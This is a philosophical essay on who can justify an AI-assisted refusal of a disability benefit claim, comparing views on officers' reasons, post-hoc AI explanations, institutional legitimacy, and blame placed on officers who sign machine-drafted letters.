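Suppose Agnes, Beth and Clara work in different offices, and each receives the same file with the same letter of reasons. Its main argument is that the doctor watched the applicant prepare a hot meal without help. Each officer reads the letter, finds it convincing and signs it.

Agnes had read the file beforehand and would have refused anyway. Whether the letter's reasons are hers depends on why she would have refused. If the doctor's observation had already persuaded her, they are hers. If she refuses nearly everyone who claims for back pain, she resembles the juror who went by the tattoo. She might also have had a good reason that isn't in the letter, such as the applicant's recent job. The letter would still mislead him, because Agnes would refuse him even if he showed that the doctor was wrong about the meal.

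Beth had been inclined to approve the claim. After reading the letter, she went back to a page of the doctor's report that she had only skimmed. She found the observation there, compared it with the rule, and looked for signs that the doctor had seen the claimant on an unusually good day. She found none and changed her mind. Although the letter led her to refuse, she now relies on what the doctor saw. If she learned that the hot meal was only a slice of toast, she would reconsider. The reasons are hers, just as a barrister's argument becomes a judge's own when the judge tests and accepts it.

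Clara sincerely agrees with the letter too. But the doctor also noted that the applicant had to rest twice while cooking, and if the system had written a letter approving the claim for that reason, Clara would have signed it just as readily. Perhaps the file is so evenly balanced that a competent officer could accept either letter. In that case, Clara should at least be able to tell the applicant what counted in his favour and why it wasn't enough. But if she would sign either letter in file after file, she is probably responding to how well the letters are written or to the system's recommendation. Her real reason for refusing this claim is then that she was given a convincing refusal letter, although she may honestly believe that her reason was the meal.

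Clara is a difficult case for Leite's account, on which sincerely accepting a reason can make it your own. He could perhaps reply that she hasn't really committed herself to a reason if she would have accepted its opposite from the same source. Either way, her signature makes her answerable for the letter, and so for reasons that didn't decide the matter for her. In *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) argue similarly that researchers who outsource intellectual work to AI enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in the result.

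The agency can't tell Beth from Clara by asking whether they read the letter and agreed with it. It could ask officers to write down a provisional decision before they see the letter. Or it could occasionally give them two letters for the same file, one arguing for each result, and ask which is wrong and where. It would take experiments to find out how many real officers resemble Clara.

### Learning reasons from a colleague, a textbook or a machine

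Beth might have learned the same thing from a colleague. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. A pupil who accepts a theorem on her teacher's word has it second-hand. Once she can follow the proof, she no longer needs the teacher's word. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends the related idea that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when speaker and hearer cooperate. If Beth can now see for herself why the meal counts against the claim, it doesn't matter that a machine pointed it out, just as it doesn't matter who first showed the pupil the proof. The letter doesn't have to report how the system reached its advice, because Beth isn't relying on the advice.

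In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) is more worried about the source. Hila calls knowledge reflective when the knower has access to the reasons that justify it. Someone who understands a proof of Pythagoras's theorem has reflective knowledge of it, while a builder may apply the theorem successfully without that knowledge. Hila argues that language models lack reflective justification for their output and only transmit, fairly reliably, information that people have already justified. Textbooks also transmit such information, and students learn most of their abstract knowledge from such sources. Hila worries that people who can easily get correct answers will stop working out why those answers are correct, so that society produces less reflective knowledge.

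The letter only partly fits this description. Nobody had already worked out whether this applicant qualifies, so the system had no justified answer to pass on. A textbook has an author, editors and thousands of readers who may notice its mistakes, whereas this letter is about one man and Beth is the first person to read it. If Hila is right about language models, nobody understands why he should be refused until Beth has checked the argument. Her understanding therefore matters more than it would if a competent colleague had written the letter.

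The source also matters when the letter contains claims Beth can't check. Suppose it adds that people with this condition usually recover within six months. A colleague could tell her which patients or study the claim was based on, and might withdraw it, whereas a language model's reply would be one more output to check. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, recommend that systems give users reasons, a confidence level, and counterfactuals, which describe changes that would alter the output. If Beth knew that the system would have recommended approval for a man who could cook only every other day, she would know what to look for in the file. That counterfactual wouldn't help her check the claim about recovery, because the file contains no evidence on it.

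### Professionals who don't understand everything

Taken strictly, the fourth view seems to disqualify much ordinary professional work. A family doctor follows a blood pressure guideline without having read the trials behind it. A judge may sign a judgment that a clerk drafted. An experienced nurse can often see that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. The benefits officer would have understood little of the doctor's examination.

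Hila replies that nobody can fully justify more than a fraction of what they believe, so people have to divide the work. Each person has a duty to apply the highest standards in her own field and to keep asking whether her sources in other fields are reliable. Structural engineers should be able to reflect on the reasons for the standards they build to, but commuters may cross the bridge without doing so. The officer's field is applying the rules on disability support. She can take the doctor's word about the applicant's joints, but she has to understand why the doctor's findings lead to a refusal under these rules.

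This standard works fairly well for the family doctor, who can explain why the guideline applies to her patient, and for a judge who has discussed the case with her clerk and could defend the draft. A judge who signs a draft unread fails the standard, but most people would think she should. The nurse is a harder case. Her hunch is a good reason to call a doctor, and in an emergency it may justify acting at once. A hunch wouldn't be enough to justify refusing someone support for a year, because he would have no way to contest it.

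A weakness remains, because the officer's own field depends on how the agency divides the work. The agency could redefine her job as checking that each letter is complete and correctly addressed, and she would then have no duty to understand the reasons. A colleague who drafted the letter would still understand them, but if a machine drafted it, perhaps nobody at the agency would. Defenders of the fourth view therefore have to insist that someone understand each refusal, whatever the job descriptions require. With forty files on her desk, the officer could do that only if the agency gave her more time or fewer claims.

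## Fifth view: good reasons justify, whoever finds them

Agnes, Beth and Clara signed the same letter, but on the fourth view only an officer who had decided for the reasons it gave could justify the refusal. People who hold the fifth view ask only whether those reasons are good. If what the doctor saw shows that the applicant doesn't qualify, it justifies all three refusals equally, and it would also justify a refusal that a machine had sent without any officer involved.

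Babic and colleagues defend this view by distinguishing motivating reasons from normative ones. They argue that an explanation of a decision should give the motivating reason, which nobody can do for an opaque system. An after-the-fact list of factors is presented as that reason but is something else. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can find by thinking about the case, without looking inside the system. They conclude that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

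They add that an explanation often doesn't tell people what they want to know. A hospital that uses a system to predict when patients will die could explain a prediction perfectly and still not know whether to tell the patient. An explanation can also destroy trust. They imagine a simple, open method of allocating organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People trust the method less once they understand it. The example shows that understanding isn't enough for trust, but it also suggests that how a system reaches its results can matter. A patient given only a list of good reasons for his place in the queue would never have found out about the car.

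The idea also appears in writing on medical policy. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to a hammer, saying that people ask only whether the person using it did a good job, not how the hammer works. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, recommends evaluating unexplainable tools by whether they are justifiable.

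### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues discuss the case of Tom, who needs a kidney and asks why a system has put him so low in the queue. To justify his place, the hospital would have to consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he and the other patients could expect. It might also hold that race and religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

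They then consider an extreme version of the case, with 100 patients in the queue. Fifty are Black, aged 20 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are white, aged 50 to 60 and in poor health. The system gives the first 50 places to the white patients. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, though someone might defend it as the result of a neutral procedure if coin flips had determined it. They think a random procedure might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would normally be the wrong way to allocate kidneys.

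The coin-flip defence causes trouble for the fifth view because a justification that appeals to a fair procedure depends on a true account of how the decision was made, which the fifth view was supposed to make unnecessary. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would be right not to believe that one took place. Even if he believed it, "we drew lots" would justify his place only if somebody really drew lots.

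The hospital could also tell Tom that it puts the sickest patients first. Babic and colleagues treat that as a respectable starting point in another example about a flu outbreak. Tom might reply that an older patient in poor health would gain fewer years from the kidney, and he might win the argument. But the hospital would still have had a respectable answer for him, even if race had actually determined the order.

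### The appeal court

According to Babic and colleagues, courts already work the way the fifth view recommends. A judge in an American federal appeal court usually takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she still reviews the reasons he wrote down. When a judge interprets the phrase "navigable waters" in a statute, a private wish to protect wetlands may move him without his knowing it, but it does not affect how persuasive his reading is.

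The paper allows one exception, which it calls extreme, for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. It's hard to limit the exception to bribery. Suppose a judge takes a bribe and then writes a flawless opinion that an honest judge could have written. If only the quality of the reasons matters, the losing side has no complaint. Yet most people would want a new trial, because the loser was entitled to a judge who decided on the merits. The benefits applicant could claim the same entitlement.

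Perhaps courts treat bribes differently because a bribe leaves evidence, such as a bank transfer, whereas an inquiry into every judge's motives would never end. That is a good reason for appeal courts to look only at the written opinion in most cases. But a limit on what courts can find out doesn't settle whether a decision made on bad grounds is justified.

An appeal court can also ignore motives because the trial offered other protections. Both sides could present evidence and answer each other in front of the judge. The applicant for disability support may have had no hearing, so if nobody looks at how the agency decided, he has fewer protections than the losing side in a trial.

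### Robbins on decisions and deciders

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argued that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation. When she starts dancing and can't say why, he doesn't mind, and it would be absurd to require that all children be explicable. No explanation is needed when software blocks a suspicious card payment, because the customer can confirm the payment. But refusing someone a loan requires an explanation, whether a person or a machine decides. Babic and colleagues present their account as a way of explaining the decision itself, as Robbins wanted.

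But he only partly supports this view. He wants the person using a system to know which considerations contributed to its output, so that she can accept, challenge or overrule it. He imagines playing the best possible chess move because it makes the board look balanced. He thinks the move is justified, but that nobody should take his advice about the next one. He also thinks that if a system labels a man dangerous because of his race, that explanation doesn't justify the label, even if the man is dangerous.

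The two works also treat children's excuses differently. Robbins separates a description of the child's movement ("I raised my right arm") from the consideration the child acted on ("he took my favorite stuffed animal"). Babic and colleagues imagine a child who throws a rock at a window and starts describing how she picked it up. They say her parents want to know why she thought throwing it was acceptable. They are surely right that parents don't want an account of her arm movements, but they leave out the consideration she acted on. Parents usually care whether a girl hit her brother out of jealousy or to stop him hurting the cat.

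Robbins also argued that a person can check a machine learning system's explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if she knows that, programmers can write the rules by hand and don't need machine learning. He concluded that people should not use machine learning to make any decision that requires an explanation.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This works when the school can measure what it is aiming for. In the benefits case, everyone might agree that pain, stamina and recent work are relevant. But past files show only how much pain officers expected people to put up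 with to cook a meal, not how much they should have to put up with, so the weight given to pain needs a separate justification.

### Justifiable AI and the patient's values

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) find it objectionably authoritarian for a doctor to tell a patient which treatment is best for her without showing her how it fits what she cares about. They object even when he has known her for thirty years, he is right, and she has good grounds to believe him.

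Their main case is Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An opaque system that aims to maximize quality-adjusted years of life recommends palliative care. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy and can't say why the system didn't. It might have predicted severe side effects, or that Alice wouldn't live six months even with chemotherapy. Either prediction could change her mind, but she can't learn of it from the recommendation alone.

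They propose a hypothetical model, Justifiable AI, in which a second system based on a large language model writes one or more arguments for the first system's recommendation. In Alice's case, it argues that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make it moderately worse. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice answers that she wants the six months and can bear the discomfort, so she and Bob reject the recommendation.

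The argument doesn't have to match how the first system reached its result. Muralidharan and colleagues draw a comparison with software that identifies birds in photographs. A companion program can point out the features that make a bird a Western Grebe, although there is no reason to think the first program used those features. Muralidharan and colleagues think revealing how the system worked would often give Alice the wrong information, since a system can reach the right recommendation through considerations she doesn't accept.

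This is persuasive in Alice's case because the choice is hers. Even an argument that a language model made up can help her see what she would have to value for palliative care to be right. The benefits applicant can't reject the agency's decision just because it doesn't fit his priorities, so a generated argument is more useful to someone who is still choosing than to someone an agency has already refused.

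In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose giving people in his position a different kind of document, a "justification" that states the norms and values guiding an institution's use of a system. They explicitly exclude generated text that rationalises a single output. A justification should present several points of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. They drafted two for a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. Its deployment stopped in 2020. The first justification sets out arguments for and against the claim that wrong classifications could harm people. The second lists the ethical principles that, according to the institution, guided the system's development.

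Such a sheet might help the applicant argue that the agency should not use the system at all, but it wouldn't tell him what in his file counted against him. Kolářová and Schmude also warn that institutions can tune justifications to satisfy readers while the system discriminates, so they want explanations as well as justifications.

### Who could justify the refusal

If good reasons are enough, the officer who refused because of the percentage could read the doctor's report the next morning and, if it supports the refusal, use it to justify what she did. Her successor, the applicant's neighbour or a law student who found the file ten years later could do the same without having taken part in the decision. They would only have to avoid presenting the report as the officer's reason at the time, since Babic and colleagues accept that a narrative is a worse justification the more it misleads.

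On this view, the list of factors carries no special weight because, according to Babic and colleagues, the software behind it doesn't reliably pick out morally relevant considerations. The letter justifies the decision to the extent that its arguments are good, whoever drafted it.

This makes justifying a decision rather like proving a theorem, which is partly right. But the neighbour can show that the refusal was correct without being able to bind the agency. If he argues that resting twice while cooking is compatible with cooking "reliably", the agency may still apply another standard to the next applicant. The fifth view covers what makes the reasons good, but not whose statement counts as the agency's or who must answer if the reasons fail. Babic and colleagues say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy, but identifying those people requires another theory.

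They still regard justification as a task for humans and doubt that anyone should automate it, at least for now. They argue that facts alone can't determine which ethical principle to adopt, and that nobody has a "moral microscope" for observing moral facts. A system trained on people's preferences would learn at most what the majority believes, and majorities have supported slavery.

These arguments don't establish their conclusion, because an officer can't derive values from facts either, and she has no instrument for detecting moral facts. If a good reason justifies a decision no matter who finds it, a sound moral argument is still sound when a language model wrote it. Muralidharan and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the one making these arguments, let a language model draft the moral arguments and leave the doctor and patient to judge them.

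Their account also contains a better ground. They write that whether Tom's place is justifiable depends on society's moral commitments. A machine can't commit a society to a principle, just as your neighbour can't make your promises for you. That would show that people must choose the principles by which an agency decides. But this argument depends on who has the standing to choose, which the second and sixth views address, and it doesn't require a human to write or even find the reasons for a particular refusal.

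### Two letters for one file

Suppose the doctor watched the applicant cook a hot meal and noted that he rested twice. The file also shows that he left a part-time job after three weeks because of pain. The officer asks a language model for two letters, one for each possible decision.

The refusing letter argues that he finished the meal safely and without help, that short rests are an ordinary way to manage a bad back, and that the job involved lifting, which cooking doesn't. The granting letter argues that one meal in front of a doctor shows little about an ordinary week, that he needed two rests to finish even that one, and that the job shows what happens when he has to make an effort every day. The letters are equally persuasive, and every factual statement in them is true.

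The agency is over budget, so the officer sends the refusal. The applicant receives respectable reasons and can't tell that the other letter existed. The officer is using a pretext, which means deciding on bad grounds and defending the decision with good ones. People have always done this, but writing a good pretext used to take some skill. A language model can write one in seconds, for whichever result the agency wants.

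A defender of the fifth view can answer that only sound reasons justify, and persuasive letters may be unsound. If a tribunal has ruled that "reliably" means on most days, and the evidence shows that the applicant can cook only twice a week, the refusal letter is unsound however well it reads. Muralidharan and colleagues expect a sufficiently detailed argument to reveal which assumption or inference is mistaken, so the letters can still help someone who checks them. But if the model writes equally persuasive letters for right and wrong decisions, a letter's persuasiveness is no evidence that the refusal was right.

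The answer works less well if the rules leave room for judgement. Suppose no tribunal has ruled on the question and a fair officer could have decided either way. Both letters then give adequate reasons, so the fifth view would justify either result, yet which one the applicant got depended on the budget. It could just as easily have depended on his surname. The letter he received may contain no faulty sentence for him to point to.

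### Reviewing many decisions together

The best reply is to look at many decisions at once. Babic and colleagues suggest this in the flu example, where a hospital treats the sickest patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The hospital may be able to keep the rule if the white patients really are sicker, but it may have to drop the rule if it is worse at recognising illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues also object to switching halfway from treating the sickest first to treating the poorest first to balance the totals, unless the hospital admits the change and can justify it.

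The same approach can expose a pretext. Suppose independent assessors pick out 300 borderline benefits claims, 200 from people born in the country and 100 from people born abroad. The agency refused 100 of the first group (50 per cent) and 80 of the second (80 per cent). If the two groups' claims are equally strong and the agency treats them alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Each of the 180 refusal letters may read well by itself, but comparing them may show that the agency counted two rests as coping for one applicant and as failing for another.

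The fifth view can explain what is wrong here without examining motives. A similar applicant received support, and that is itself a normative reason to support this one, so a letter that ignores it isn't sound after all. Kolářová and Schmude likewise think that institutions, not the people affected, should be responsible for evaluating whether automated decisions are legitimate, because individual complaints can't fix systemic problems. Comparing cases won't always be easy, though, because two files are never identical and a capable language model can usually find some difference to cite.

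If the agency had refused people born abroad at the same rate as the other group, it would have refused about 50 of those 80 people. The review suggests that about 30 lost support through unequal treatment, but it may not show which 30. A person born abroad whose claim the agency refused can say that there is roughly a three in eight chance he was one of them. The agency could decide all 80 claims again by a single standard, and people who hold the fifth view could support that.

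Small groups are harder to protect. If the agency had refused eight of only ten such applicants, chance would produce eight or more refusals about once in 18 times even if the true rate were 50 per cent. Some pretexts also leave no pattern. Suppose the officer refuses a borderline claim because the applicant complained about her last month, and she has a language model write the letter giving reasons. A fair colleague who reconsidered the claim might refuse it for exactly the reasons in the letter. On the fifth view the applicant would then have no grounds for complaint, even though the officer refused him out of spite.

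## Sixth view: the office or institution gives the reasons

If an officer refused an applicant's claim out of spite a month after he complained about her, he would probably object that she should never have handled it. A well-run agency would have passed his file to somebody else. He can make this objection without knowing her motive or finding a fault in her refusal letter, because it is about who was entitled to decide.

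On the sixth view, the right to say why a decision was made comes from a role. The legislature gives the agency the power to decide disability claims, and the agency appoints the officer to use that power. The reasons she gives in that role are the agency's reasons, so her successor can defend the refusal at an appeal hearing. A surgeon who knows more, or a more accurate machine, can't speak for the agency.

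### From authority to a duty to explain

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the political argument behind this view. Someone has power over you, in his sense, if she can shape your prospects, options and attitudes and you can't do the same to her. Using that power for good ends gives it what Lazar calls substantive justification, but she should also follow proper procedures and have the right to use it. He denies that competence gives anyone that right. A wise and kind dictator still rules over people who ought to be his equals, and they have good reason to overthrow him. Lazar argues that the right comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power, usually through democratic processes.

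His argument then goes from authority to explanation:

1. Except where something of overwhelming importance is at stake, people may exercise power over others only if they have authorisation and follow proper procedures.
2. Both conditions depend on publicity: any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful satisfy them.
3. To determine this, people need to know who made the decisions and how.
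4. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools they used.

Lazar supports the second step by imagining a state that always acts well, but whose citizens can never find out whether it follows its own rules. He thinks such a state lacks legitimacy almost by definition. He also compares authorisation with consent. If you lend someone your car while you are abroad, your neighbour has reason to stop the borrower from driving off unless the borrower can show that you agreed, for instance by producing the keys.

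In another of Lazar's examples, a town deputises 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He can't show he is a constable, and Lazar concludes the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

A badge would prove the constable's authority but wouldn't tell you why he picked on you. The example therefore supports a duty to prove authorisation, but it isn't enough to support a duty to give reasons. Lazar's better argument for giving reasons is about accountability, since citizens can't challenge a rule they can't see. In the Australian Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. An explanation of its decisions revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Lazar also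 argues that a community governs itself less if it can't tell why its representatives act as they do. He compares such a community to someone who follows a horoscope in everything and happens to do well.

The explanations he wants cover the rules and evidence the decision-maker used, whether she treated like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who contributed to it. They don't require anyone to analyse her private motives. In the case of the spiteful officer, the complaint and a record of who handled the claim would be enough to show that something had gone wrong.

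Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the whole political community. An agency can often meet it by explaining its system to the community's representatives, without explaining every decision. Lazar's proper procedures also entitle a person who faces an adverse decision to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. The applicant needs this entitlement because he would learn little about his own claim from a general explanation of the system.

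### Accuracy and public acceptance

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with something else. Some equate it with public acceptance, following Max Weber's idea that authority rests on people's belief in it. But the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron, which both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day and companies keep the systems' designs secret. Other writers assume that accuracy, expertise, fairness or efficiency settles who should hold power.

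Even if the benefits system is right more often than the officers, and most claimants say in a survey that they are happy with it, the company that built it doesn't gain a right to decide what cooking "reliably" means. But on the earlier figures, an agency that ignored the system would decide ten more claims in every hundred wrongly, and having the right to decide doesn't excuse that. The agency therefore has a strong reason to use the system, provided that the agency still makes the policy.

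Stone and Mittelstadt don't think every automated decision needs fresh authorisation. An employer who already has the right to hire and fire, for example, may not need it. They are concerned about new holders of power, especially outside designers. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used in deciding whom to detain before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. Lazar adds that if Northpointe's chief executive told the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect dozens of jurisdictions.

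Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation, since governments use it within systems that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the parties to the relationship have changed. Whether they are right in a given case seems to depend on what the supplier decides. If it fits a model to the agency's detailed instructions, it is like the firm that prints the claim forms. If it chooses which past decisions the system should treat as correct, it is making policy without authorization.

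### Reasons for permitting a system

Political philosophers influenced by John Rawls hold that state power must rest on reasons that citizens with different religions and values could accept, which they call public reason. Jocelyn Maclure argued from this idea that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Critics had pointed out that human minds are opaque too. Maclure answered that institutions make up for this through court proceedings and administrative reviews, and that opaque AI systems have nothing comparable.

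Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that institutions give the reasons. Before a medical tool reaches a patient, it normally goes through clinical trials, a regulator's review of its safety and effectiveness, and sometimes a further study of whether a public health service should pay for it. Doctors then have professional guidelines on its use. Each stage produces reasons for using the tool, and none requires anyone to know how the tool reaches its results.

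Da Silva thinks public reason demands too much if it requires an account of how a system operates, because nobody requires this for drugs and the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. If it requires only reasons for permitting the system, he agrees, but then it does not support a general requirement of explainability. He imagines a tool that keeps outperforming the average doctor on varied groups of patients, while an analysis of its inputs gives an odd account of what it relies on. He would investigate further but keep using the tool, though he is most confident about lower-risk tools.

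Lazar had considered the medical comparison and thought it did not generalise. In medicine, researchers can test a tool in controlled trials, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. A benefits agency has no such test, and it saves money each time it refuses someone.

Da Silva also claims that unexplained systems can satisfy Daniels and Sabin's standard for rationing health care, "accountability for reasonableness". The standard requires public decisions, relevant reasons, opportunities to appeal, and regulation that guarantees all three. The claim is plausible for a decision about whether to fund a drug for everyone with a certain illness. It is less plausible for an individual refusal, because an applicant who has only a percentage would not know what to argue in his appeal. Reasons for permitting the system explain why the agency uses it, but they do not answer his question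 about why it refused him.

### The organisation

Many of the choices behind the refusal were made before the officer saw the file. The agency bought the system, tested it and decided how officers should use it, perhaps years before she joined. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Zeynep Pamuk concludes that the officials who buy and use a system should justify it to the public. These officials might call on its designers to defend particular choices.

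Pamuk distinguishes five things someone could justify: the result in an individual case, the rule or algorithm, the choice of what the system should optimise, how its developers trained it to do that and how well, and its effects on society. Explanations of AI usually deal with the first two. She would concentrate on the other three, because they involve political choices that citizens can understand and dispute without knowing how the model works.

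The benefits system may predict past officers' decisions rather than who qualifies under the rules. The agency could defend that choice of target by comparing the system's results with a specialist panel's, or it could admit that it had no better data. The officer can do neither, and she can't correct the choice if it was a bad one.

The organisation is therefore better placed than the officer to justify the system, but this may not be enough for the person affected. Pamuk discusses the "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, under which the US State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence. A public defence of the whole policy would have let citizens contest it, but a student would still have needed to know which of her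 posts the government objected to.

### The human and the system as one agent

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine suggest looking at the human and the AI system together. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which treats some thinking as the joint work of people and their tools, and adapt Croce's account of the intellectual virtues of groups. In their view, when the human "successfully appropriates" the system, a hybrid agent emerges that can become both an expert and an authority. They think people should direct their trust at this hybrid.

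Much depends on what counts as appropriation. Beth has some claim to have made the system part of her own thinking, because she checked the letter against the file. Clara would have signed a letter for either result, so it would be more accurate to describe her as part of the system.

Even if the hybrid exists, someone has to speak for it, and only the human part can answer for anything. Koskinen considers a similar proposal for science, in which a researcher takes responsibility for the whole without understanding the AI part. Koskinen finds this unsatisfactory because there may be nobody who understands that part.

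*Vibe-Creation* (2026) is more favorable to hybrids, holding that a human and an AI system can produce ideas that belong to neither alone, but it maintains that the human can't answer for a decision by pointing to the partnership. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds that greater reliability wouldn't change this, because accountability can't be delegated. But the person who is accountable may still be unable to justify the decision. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, point out that AI extensions can increase a person's abilities as a moral agent but can also undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility. An officer who has relied on the system for years may be worse at defending a refusal than she was before.

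The hybrid is at best an epistemic authority. Nobody appointed it to decide claims, and it ceases to exist when the officer goes on leave. The agency can still give the applicant the answer he needs.

### Blame without the power to judge

An agency can also use its officers to shield itself from blame. Suppose the officer has 40 files to get through in seven and a half hours, and a proper check takes 25 minutes. She can check 18 files and has to sign the other 22 letters more or less unread. If the system is wrong about one claim in ten, about two of those 22 applicants will get the wrong result in a letter she signed.

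The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator in a moral crumple zone protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, give a test for whether approval is more than ceremonial. They wrote it for research teams, but it also applies here. The person who approves must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and, in practice, overrule the recommendation or refer it upwards. They also note that whoever selects the options and evidence can shape a decision without any formal power to make it. The officer fails the first part of the test on 22 files. If her manager also questions every departure from the system's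 advice, she may fail the last part on all 40.

More time wouldn't remove the whole difficulty. In *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Walton (2026) describes a recruiter who works from an AI system's ranking of job applicants. She can always overrule it, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off each decision. But the system's definition of a "high performer" comes from old hiring records that she never examined, and she treats the ranking as evidence of merit. The firm can trace the decision to her, although she never judged the question it depended on. Walton thinks a system's good track record makes this worse, because it gives people a sound reason to stop checking. He expects responsibility that nobody exercised to fall on whoever is least able to refuse it.

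Unlike the recruiter, the benefits officer isn't supposed to choose the standard, because the legislature has chosen it and she would exceed her powers by substituting her own. So we can't demand that she personally judge everything the refusal depends on. Walton allows for this, since he asks who settled each question and with what authority, and he accepts institutions as authors. The legislature might settle what the benefit is for, a senior official how much pain is too much, and the officer what this man's medical report shows. The problem arises when the system has derived a standard for pain from old files and nobody with the power to set one has considered it.

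This also suggests how to divide the blame. The officer is at fault if she had time to read the doctor's report and didn't. The agency is at fault for the 22 unread letters, because it set the workload, and for a standard that nobody chose. The agency can discipline an officer for her own carelessness without blaming her for the rest.

### What a signature does

When the officer signs the refusal letter, a draft that she could have thrown away becomes the agency's statement of its reasons, and the applicant can hold the agency to them. The applicant's neighbour could not do this by signing the letter. The officer can because she already has justificatory authority, and signing is one way of exercising it. Her signature is also evidence, like the car keys in Lazar's example, that the letter came from someone entitled to send it.

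An official's signature can't make up for a judgement that she didn't make. If an agency requires a signature as proof that a human made the decision, it can't tell from the signature whether the official did more than sign.

The sixth view may not even require anyone to read the letters. The agency could announce that every letter the system produces states the agency's reasons, much as a bank stands by statements that no employee has read. If the legislature allowed it to decide claims this way, the letters would be the agency's reasons, and it would need staff who could defend any letter that an applicant challenged. But if one applicant in ten appeals, nobody will examine the other nine letters. The duty Lazar describes, to explain how decisions are made, would require the agency to admit this, and the public might then withdraw its permission. People who hold the fourth view would object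 earlier, because they think somebody should judge each claim before the agency refuses it.

### The cut-off, the list and the letter

A percentage leads to a refusal only if someone has chosen a cut-off. Suppose the agency refuses everyone below 25 per cent. The applicant scored 20, so he would have got an interview if the cut-off had been 15. Whoever chose 25 had more influence on his case than the officer did. If the agency's director chose it after weighing wrongful refusals against the cost of more interviews, she can defend it to the applicant and the public. If it was the supplier's default setting, nobody with the authority to choose the cut-off did so. The officer can tell the applicant what the cut-off is, but she shouldn't take the blame for it if her instructions don't allow her to depart from it.

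The list of factors may show that the system relies on something the agency has no right to count. Hospital visits may be an example, because the rules are about everyday tasks, and a man who lives two hours from a hospital may rarely visit it however ill he is. The agency should decide whether such visits may count, rather than leaving the decision to the officer alone. Pamuk gives the agency a reason to be careful about what it tells applicants. Explaining what would have changed a result also gives the state power over how people live, since those who badly need the outcome have little choice but to act on the explanation. If claimants learn that a short period of part-time work lowers their chances, some will stop trying to work.

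When the officer signs the letter, the reasons in it become the agency's, even though a machine drafted them. She may have the power to decide, in a single case, that a man who rests twice while cooking can still cook "reliably". But if twenty officers sign 500 letters with that reading in a month, the agency has in effect adopted a policy that nobody with the authority to make it has considered. A senior official should decide the question and publish the answer. Officers could then cite it in their letters, and applicants who thought it too harsh would know whose decision to challenge.

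## Whether the reasons an AI system states are the ones that produced its output

An officer may tell an applicant that his part-time work lowered the score an AI system gave him. This is true only if the system scored him lower because he works part-time, and not every view of justification requires the officer to know whether it did.

If she defers to the percentage, or relies on it as she would on a blood test, she can refuse him without knowing what produced it. But if she gives the system's reasons as the reasons for the refusal, they have to be the ones that produced the percentage. The same is true for an officer who vouches for the list of factors, and for an agency that owes the public a true account of how it decides. Beth based her decision on what she found in the file, so she doesn't need the letter to match how the system worked, and on the fifth view nobody does.

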